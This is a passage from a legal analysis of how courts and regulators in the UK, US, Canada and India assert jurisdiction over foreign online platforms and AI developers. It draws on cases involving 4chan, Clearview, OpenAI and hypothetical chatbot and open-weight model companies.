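Only the target-market test resembles purposeful availment. A service with many British users has a link even if it never sought them. The risk test doesn't require the operator to know of any users or try to attract them, and it comes as close as any of these laws to making foreseeable use enough. But the service must also be dangerous, which recalls the weight Justice Stevens gave in *Asahi* to the hazardous character of the goods.

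4chan, an American message board with no presence outside the United States, is disputing that the UK's Online Safety Act applies to it. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, maintains that the Act covers any service with UK users or a UK target market, wherever its operator is based, according to Burges Salmon's *4chan challenges Ofcom's jurisdiction under the UK's Online Safety Act*. Ofcom decided that 4chan was covered because the site claimed to have more than 20 million visitors a month, over 7% of them British. Katten's *Dear Ofcom, your case is legally void* puts the British audience at 1.4 million a month.

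Ofcom didn't need the risk test, and its case against 4chan might have met the American test too. According to an American judge's account in Reason's *4chan & Kiwi Farms Can't Sue U.K. Internet Regulator in American Court* (2026), Ofcom said that 4chan used its British audience to sell advertising. That audience was 4chan's second largest, after the American one. The company therefore knew about its British users and made money from them, as Meta did in Vermont. 4chan could reply that nobody had shown it had contracts with British advertisers, and that its site was the same everywhere.

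In April 2025 Ofcom formally demanded 4chan's written assessment of the risk of illegal content on the site. 4chan didn't provide it, and in October Ofcom fined the company £20,000, plus daily penalties that came to £6,000. In March 2026 it added £450,000 for failing to use age checks to keep children from pornography, £50,000 over the risk assessment and £20,000 over the site's terms of service, according to Curcio (2026), in *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*.

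4chan and the operator of the forum Kiwi Farms had meanwhile sued Ofcom in Washington, D.C., arguing that its demands violated their constitutional right to free speech. Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the suit on 15 September 2026. He held that Ofcom is part of the British government under the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act, which protects foreign states and their agencies from most American lawsuits. He found that the Act's exception for commercial activity did not apply, because private businesses do not issue regulatory demands.

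The ruling did not decide whether the fines were lawful or whether 4chan owed them. Contreras wrote that the companies were trying to use American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield". They could defend themselves if Ofcom came to the United States to collect.

### Collecting a fine abroad

If Ofcom asked an American court to enforce a penalty, it would probably lose. American courts have long refused to enforce other countries' penalties. Chief Justice Marshall stated the rule in 1825: "The Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another." Most states have also adopted some version of the Uniform Foreign-Country Money Judgments Recognition Act, a model law that does not cover fines or other penalties.

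Judge Contreras mentioned this rule without needing to. Byrne (2026), in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*, quotes his remark that American courts "are not necessarily required to enforce foreign penal judgments". The judge also noted that they generally decline to enforce judgments that violate the Constitution, and cited a 1995 case in which a court refused to enforce a British libel award. Byrne, who is 4chan's lawyer, reads these remarks as a near-certain prediction. They are dicta, but they describe settled law on fines.

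For an AI developer, the rule on penalties matters more than the one on speech. An American court could refuse to enforce a fine under the EU's AI Act for missing technical documentation even if the fine raised no free-speech issue. The refusal would not depend on the developer's contacts with Europe, so a company with 10 million European subscribers and no European assets could rely on the rule as easily as Company B.

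Purposeful availment matters again when a private person tries to collect a foreign judgment in the United States. Suppose a woman in Manchester wins damages in an English court from Company A, whose chatbot gave her dangerous advice, and Company A keeps its money in a New York bank. Her award isn't a penalty, because in 1892 the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished laws that punish an offense against the public from laws that compensate an injured person. But under the model law, an American judge cannot recognize her judgment if the English court lacked personal jurisdiction over Company A.

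The model law lists grounds for the foreign court's jurisdiction that are always sufficient, including a headquarters in the foreign country, an earlier agreement to be sued there, and a local office from whose business the claim arose. None of these applies to Company A in England. The judge may accept other grounds, and American judges often ask whether the company's contacts would have satisfied the minimum-contacts test. If Company A had thousands of paying British customers, the woman should succeed. If it had blocked British users and she got around the block, Company A could raise in New York the objection to jurisdiction that English law did not let it raise in Manchester.

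A company that appears in the foreign court only to contest jurisdiction keeps this objection, but one that argues the merits there normally loses it. A developer with no British assets therefore has a reason to stay out of the case and wait.

Ofcom's ability to collect fines depends heavily on whether a company has assets in the UK. *Online Safety Act* (2026), a letter from Griffiths, Ofcom's director for online safety, to a House of Lords committee, reports 31 fines on 11 providers, totalling more than £7 million. Two providers had paid a combined £135,000, less than 2% of the total. If a company has UK assets, Ofcom can get a court judgment and send bailiffs. Otherwise, it may have to hire specialists abroad to find out who owns the company and where its money is, then persuade a foreign court to recognize the British judgment. Some operators have incorporated in places that publish little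 about owners.

Most of Ofcom's early cases concerned small, risky sites based overseas, so the figures don't predict what a large AI developer would do. Griffiths expects bigger companies to pay, because they are more likely to have British assets. A company with an office, staff and customers in London also risks losing more than the amount of the fine if it doesn't pay.

### Blocking, app stores and local partners

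When a regulator can't make a foreign developer pay, it can turn to the companies between the developer and its users, many of which have offices and assets in the country. The Online Safety Act lets Ofcom ask a British court for "business disruption measures", which work even if the developer doesn't comply. One kind of order makes payment, advertising and search companies stop supporting a service, and another makes internet providers or app stores block access to it.

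Griffiths told the committee that the powers have gaps. Ofcom can seek an order only against a service that is still breaking the rules, and an unpaid fine does not count as breaking them. A site that blocks British users avoids these orders, although it still owes the fine and could reopen to the UK at any time. He suggested that Parliament could allow orders over unpaid fines, orders in advance against sites that have withdrawn, and orders that extend automatically to copies of a blocked site.

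In an American case, a geographic block helps a company argue that the court has no power over it. Ofcom treats a block as ending the breach, but the fine remains unpaid. According to a report by the political blog Guido Fawkes, quoted in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026), Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told a parliamentary committee in October 2026 that four of the sites with unpaid fines had blocked the UK and three were running unchanged. Ofcom got no money from the four, but British children can no longer easily open those sites, which is part of what it wanted.

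Byrne expects Ofcom to try to have 4chan blocked. He says his client has accepted this possibility and that British users could get around a block with a VPN. He also says that Ofcom has sent orders to about 200 American platforms and that only four refused, all of them his clients. If he is right, most of the companies did at least something Ofcom asked, though no judge in either country had ruled on Ofcom's power over them.

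Some American politicians want to reduce this pressure. Two bills before Congress, the GRANITE Act and the HOMEFRONT Act, would remove the immunity that defeated 4chan's lawsuit, so that Americans could sue foreign agencies over such orders. Byrne supports both. They could discourage foreign regulators from sending demands to the United States, but would not stop a British court from ordering a British internet provider to block a site.

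App stores are an especially convenient place to control chatbots, because two companies run the main ones and both do business almost everywhere. In Italy, DeepSeek took down its own app after questions from the Garante. Its website stayed open, and the Garante addressed its order to two companies in China. Disobeying the order carried criminal penalties, but those may not worry managers who never travel to Italy.

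All these methods work best against Company A, which depends on a website, an app and card payments. If a British court cut those off, Company A would lose most of its British users within days, apart from those with VPNs.

Company B takes no payments and hosts its weights on Hugging Face. The AI Act lets the Commission require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, but Company B cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. The Commission could instead press Hugging Face, which has an office in Paris, to block downloads from the EU using a setting it already offers. That would block them from Company B's page, but the Brazilian volunteer's copy would stay available until someone found it too.

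A hospital in Lyon that has already downloaded the weights could keep using them. But the AI Act covers organizations in the EU that use AI systems, so a French regulator could regulate the hospital directly, wherever the model came from.

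## How courts in Canada and India draw the line

Canadian and Indian courts, like American ones, limit their power over foreign companies. Canadian judges look mainly at objective facts, such as where a wrong took place, and give little weight to what the company intended. In India, the Delhi High Court borrowed purposeful availment from American cases and added a requirement about commercial transactions.

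### Two holidays in Cuba

Morgan Van Breda suffered catastrophic injuries on a beach in Cuba, and Claude Charron died while scuba diving in the same country. Both accidents led to lawsuits in Ontario against Club Resorts, a Cayman Islands company that managed the two hotels involved. Club Resorts argued that Ontario's courts had no power over it and that a Cuban court would be a better place for the trials. The Supreme Court of Canada rejected both arguments in *Club Resorts Ltd. v. Van Breda* (2012).

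A Canadian court can hear a case against an outsider if there is a "real and substantial connection" between the dispute and the province. The Supreme Court of Canada thought that judges needed something more predictable than a general sense of fairness, so it listed four facts that normally establish the connection when someone sues over a tort (a civil wrong such as negligence):

- The defendant lives or is based in the province.
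- The defendant carries on business in the province.
- The tort was committed in the province.
- A contract connected with the dispute was made in the province.

The plaintiff needs only one of these. The defendant can then try to show that the fact points to little or no relationship between the dispute and the province. Judges can also add similar connections to the list. In Van Breda's own case, a contract made in Ontario was enough.

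A defendant that loses on jurisdiction can still ask the judge to decline the case, but it has to show that another court is clearly more appropriate.

None of the four facts depends on whether the defendant sought a connection with the province. In Canada, a contract made in the province or a tort committed there creates a presumption of jurisdiction. In the United States, *Burger King* held that a contract with someone in the forum does not automatically create jurisdiction, and an injury there does not either.

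Carrying on business in a province comes closest to purposeful availment. The Supreme Court of Canada did not want companies to face lawsuits everywhere, so it said that advertising in a province, or having a website that people there can open, does not by itself count as carrying on business there. A company needs some actual presence in the province, such as an office or regular visits. The court did not decide whether selling over the internet could count.

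The place of a tort is harder to identify when a maker is careless in one province and its product injures someone in another. The same court had dealt with that problem in 1973 in *Moran v. Pyle National*, where an electrician in Saskatchewan was killed while removing a spent light bulb. The manufacturer had no property or sales staff in the province and sold its bulbs through distributors. The court held that his family could sue it in Saskatchewan. People hurt by a careless maker's goods can sue it where the injury happened if the goods travelled through the normal channels of trade and the maker should have foreseen both the injury and the use of the goods there.

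Foreseeable use is therefore nearly enough for jurisdiction over this kind of claim in Canada. This rule still would not have helped the Robinsons against their New York dealer, which did not make the Audi and had not sent it to Oklahoma. It probably would have helped Robert Nicastro, because the English company's distributor sold his employer in New Jersey the machine that injured him.

### The publishers and OpenAI

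In 2024 a group of Canadian news organizations, including the Toronto Star, the Globe and Mail and CBC/Radio-Canada, sued OpenAI in Ontario for copying their articles to train its models. They claimed copyright infringement, unjust enrichment and breach of contract under their websites' terms of use.

OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case. According to JD Supra's *No Office, No Problem*, it argued that the court had no power over the subject of the dispute because any infringement had happened outside Canada. It also objected to the court's power over the company. Castanet's *News publishers’ copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead in Ontario* reports that OpenAI said it was not located in Ontario, did no business there, and had trained its models and crawled the web elsewhere. OpenAI wanted an American court to hear the case.

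Justice Kimmel of the Ontario Superior Court refused to dismiss the claims on 7 November 2025. She found that she had power over the dispute and six of the OpenAI defendants (Wolanski and Taillieu, *Ontario Court Confirms Authority Over Challenges to AI Content Use*).

The main contact was OpenAI's service to people in the province. *Canadian Courts Have Jurisdiction to Address Misappropriation by AI Companies* (2025), a law firm's commentary, concludes that foreign technology companies that offer services in Canada can be sued there even over online conduct. The ruling therefore bears on the question about online selling that *Van Breda* left open. JD Supra reads the ruling more broadly, suggesting that an effect on Canadian users or Canadian intellectual property may be enough. That reading probably overstates the ruling, because such an effect is not on the list in *Van Breda* and a judge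 would have to justify adding it.

In the music publishers' case against Anthropic in Nashville, the judge gave little weight to Tennessee residents' ability to use Claude because the publishers had to show that Anthropic had aimed its conduct at the state. The Ontario judge, by contrast, did not have to find that OpenAI had aimed anything at Ontario.

Cottier and McCann note in *Ontario Court Confirms Jurisdiction in OpenAI Copyright Dispute* that the ruling did not decide whether OpenAI infringed anyone's copyright. The ruling also left open whether the Canadian Copyright Act covers copying done on computers in another country. OpenAI can therefore raise the place of training again at trial, this time to argue that it broke no Canadian law. The ruling comes from a trial-level court, so Ontario's appeal judges are free to disagree with it.

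British Columbia courts had already counted web crawling as part of doing business in the province. In *Equustek*, a company accused a rival of passing off its products online, and in 2014 a judge ordered Google, which was not a party, to remove the rival's websites from its search results. Google had no servers, offices or resident staff in the province. The province's Court of Appeal agreed that Google carried on business there, partly because its crawler gathered information from British Columbia.

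Google objected that this reasoning would give every country jurisdiction over its search engine. The trial judge replied that it might, but that this followed from "doing business on a global scale". The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the order in 2017, although Google no longer contested jurisdiction by then. Nearly all developers of large language models collect text in a similar way, so Canadian plaintiffs will probably cite *Equustek* against them.

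### Clearview leaves Canada

Clearview AI, the face-search company also fighting a British fine, used to have a contract with the RCMP, Canada's national police. In early 2020 the privacy commissioners of Canada, Alberta, British Columbia and Quebec began a joint investigation, and Clearview withdrew from Canada that July. In February 2021 the commissioners concluded that it had broken federal and provincial privacy laws by collecting images of people's faces without consent. The three provinces then issued orders against Clearview, which it challenged in court.

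Clearview argued that a province could not regulate a company that no longer did business there. The Court of Appeal for British Columbia rejected this argument in February 2026 in *Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)*, with reasons by Iyer (2026). The decision concerns the reach of the province's privacy law, not a court's power over Clearview. Canada's constitution limits that reach to people and conduct with a sufficient connection to the province. The test is related to the one in *Van Breda* but has no list of facts. Judges look at how the province, the subject of the law and the company relate to one another, and then consider fairness to the company and respect for other governments.

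Jurisdiction was easy to establish for the period before July 2020, because Clearview had marketed its service to organizations in British Columbia, some of them on free trials, and accepted that this was doing business there. Iyer held that the regulator could still issue orders about that conduct after Clearview left. She quoted an Alberta judge who wrote that the rule of law would mean little if a company "could escape the consequences of that investigation by leaving the jurisdiction".

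After July 2020, Clearview had no customers in British Columbia but continued to collect faces from the whole web, including those of British Columbians. It said that any contact with the province was incidental because its crawler took no account of location. The judges concluded instead that access to the province was essential to Clearview's business, because the business depended on gathering faces everywhere and the company said it could not leave British Columbia out.

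Treating every place alike helped the engine maker Rotax in Texas but worked in the regulator's favour in British Columbia. Although the two courts were answering different questions, a developer that relies on this argument should expect it to go badly in Canada.

Clearview warned that a single photograph of one person in British Columbia would now subject any company in the world to the province's law. Iyer answered that this case concerned the systematic collection of billions of images, which Clearview then sold access to. Her answer protects a website that happens to record one visitor's location, but it does not settle the cases between that website and Clearview, which include most AI developers. A company that crawls the web for text also collects personal information on a huge scale, but it does not usually sell a way to identify people.

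The order requires Clearview to make its "best efforts" to stop collecting images of British Columbians' faces and to delete those it has. Clearview called this too vague to enforce. The judges noted that Clearview had agreed to limit its collection in Illinois and had never explained why it could not do something similar for British Columbia.

Alberta's Court of Appeal reached the same result on 4 December 2026. The court relied on Clearview's earlier sales in the province and on its business design, which made collecting Albertans' images unavoidable (Mach, 2026, *Alberta Court of Appeal rules Clearview AI breached privacy law*). The Court of Quebec also ruled against Clearview in 2026 (Mach, 2026). In April 2026, Clearview asked the Supreme Court of Canada for permission to appeal the British Columbia ruling.

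These victories may be hard to enforce, because a company with no Canadian customers has little in Canada that a regulator can take away. Clearview also told the commissioners early on that it could not do what they wanted.

### Banyan Tree and the Delhi High Court

India's Code of Civil Procedure lets a court hear a suit if the defendant lives or works in the court's area, or if any part of the cause of action (the facts that give the plaintiff a claim) arose there. Courts still have to decide where a claim about a website arises.

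In 2003 a Delhi High Court judge held, in a case brought by Casio, that the court had jurisdiction over a website's operator if people in Delhi could open the site. A two-judge bench of the same court overruled that view in *Banyan Tree Holding v. A. Murali Krishna Reddy* (2009). In that case, a Singapore hotel company that used the name Banyan Tree objected to a Hyderabad project called Banyan Tree Retreat. It sued in Delhi, although neither side was based there, arguing that the Hyderabad firm's website was available in the city.

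After reviewing American and other decisions, the bench held that the plaintiff had to show that the defendant had purposefully availed itself of the forum. For a website, the plaintiff must show that the defendant used the site intending to conclude a commercial transaction with a user there, and that it specifically targeted the forum and so harmed the plaintiff there. A site that only displays information and is not intended to reach people in the forum does not meet the test.

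The bench also held that a plaintiff could not rely on a single purchase arranged as a trap, since a plaintiff can easily get someone in Delhi to place an order. The plaintiff had to show real commercial dealings with users in the forum.

Because it requires a transaction, this test is narrower than the American one in some cases. The journalists in *Calder* sold nothing to anyone in California, yet California courts could still hear the case against them. But a company with regular paying customers in Delhi should find it hard to argue that it had no commercial intention there. Indian judges have also varied in how much targeting they require. In 2022 another bench of the Delhi High Court ruled for Tata Sons, the Indian conglomerate's holding company, against foreign sellers of a cryptocurrency that used the Tata name.

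### ANI's suit against OpenAI

ANI, an Indian news agency, sued OpenAI in the Delhi High Court in November 2024 for using its articles to train ChatGPT and for reproducing them in answers. Justice Amit Bansal set out four questions at the start. Three concern copyright, and the fourth is whether Indian courts can hear the case, given that OpenAI's servers are in the United States.

OpenAI told the court that it had no office or permanent establishment in India, and that it had stored its training data and trained its models abroad. ANI replied that it was based in Delhi and that OpenAI offered its service, including paid access, to people in India. Indian copyright law helps ANI because it allows a copyright owner to sue where the owner does business. OpenAI could answer that this provision decides which Indian court hears a case and does not extend Indian courts' power to companies abroad.

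The judge appointed two advisers to the court (amici curiae), the lawyer Adarsh Ramanujan and the law professor Arul George Scaria. They disagreed about whether training infringes copyright, but both thought the court had jurisdiction.

Indian jurisdiction over OpenAI is easier to defend for ChatGPT's answers than for its training. OpenAI sells subscriptions to Indian users, which fits the *Banyan Tree* test well, and if ChatGPT gives a Delhi subscriber a copy of an ANI article, the harm and the transaction are closely linked. The copying during training happened before any sale and in another country. An Indian court could take the case because of the answers and still conclude, as the Ontario court might, that its country's copyright law does not cover the training.

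OpenAI's argument based on having no office in India has also weakened. In August 2025, nine months after ANI sued, the company announced that it would open one in New Delhi. Justice Bansal heard lengthy arguments during 2025 without deciding any of the four questions.

### Companies A and B in Ontario and Delhi

Suppose Company A, in Seoul, has 40 paying customers in Ontario, and one of them takes a dangerous dose on its chatbot's advice. If the customers were in Ohio, Company A could argue that 40 accounts were too few to give a court there jurisdiction. That argument would matter much less in Ontario, because the customer could say that the tort was committed in the province, where Company A sent the bad advice and she relied on it. She would not need to show that anyone else in Ontario used the service.

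Her subscription might also count as a contract made in Ontario, depending on who made the offer. For instant communications, the usual rule is that a contract is made where the person who made the offer receives the acceptance. If Company A made the offer and she accepted it by clicking a button, the contract was probably made in Seoul. If she placed an order that Company A then accepted, it was made in Ontario.

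Company A would have a better defense if it had blocked Canada and she had used a VPN. It could argue that its service had not reached her through normal channels of trade, and that the link with Ontario was weak because she had created it by deceiving the company. A Canadian judge would probably agree, so the result would be the same as in Ohio.

Company B's position changes more. In Ohio, it should win after a bare upload because it directed nothing at the state. Suppose a clinic in Ontario reads the false statement on Company B's page that doctors have tested the model, downloads the original weights from that page, and injures a patient. The patient would argue under *Moran* that Company B carelessly released a product, could foresee its use in Ontario, and injured someone there. Hugging Face is the normal channel for distributing open models. Company B could reply that giving files away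 isn't trade and that the clinic made its own decision to use them, but it might still lose.

If the clinic had used the version altered by the programmer in Texas, Company B would have a much stronger argument. It could say that it had not released the dangerous product, and that its own carelessness was too weakly connected to Ontario.

Company B's dealings with Hugging Face would add little, because the Court of Appeal for British Columbia held in *Airbnb v. Ware* that a foreign company's relationship with other defendants, or its secondary activities, cannot by themselves create the necessary connection (Blakes, *Connections Matter*, 2026).

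A Canadian privacy regulator might not distinguish between the two companies. If both trained their models by crawling the web, both gathered Canadians' personal information, and it makes no difference to those Canadians that one company sells access to its model and the other gives the weights away. Company B would be safer if it had trained only on collections made by others. Ohio's attorney general could not make the same argument about Ohioans' personal information, because *Walden* rules it out.

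In Delhi, the *Banyan Tree* test gives very different results for the two companies. Company A's sales to forty real subscribers are commercial transactions, although it could argue that charging one worldwide price does not target India. Rupee prices or a Hindi advertising campaign would defeat that argument. Company B has no transactions with anyone in India, so a publisher suing it there for infringement would have trouble meeting the test, even if the model were extremely popular with Indian programmers.

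The patient's case is less predictable. *Banyan Tree* was about a trademark, and the underlying rule requires only that part of the cause of action arose in the court's area. A patient injured in Delhi by the model's advice could argue that part of hers arose there, without showing that Company B had sold anything or targeted India. If the judges agreed, Company B would be no better off in Delhi than in Ontario.

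Indian regulators would also find it easier to act against Company A. India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023, most of whose duties take effect in 2027, covers foreign companies that process personal data in connection with offering goods or services to people in India. Unlike the European law that the British regulator used against Clearview, it has no separate rule about monitoring, and it exempts data that people have made public themselves. Company A's subscribers would bring it under the Act. Company B could argue that a free download offered to the whole world isn't an offer to people in India, and much of the data it took from the web would be exempt.
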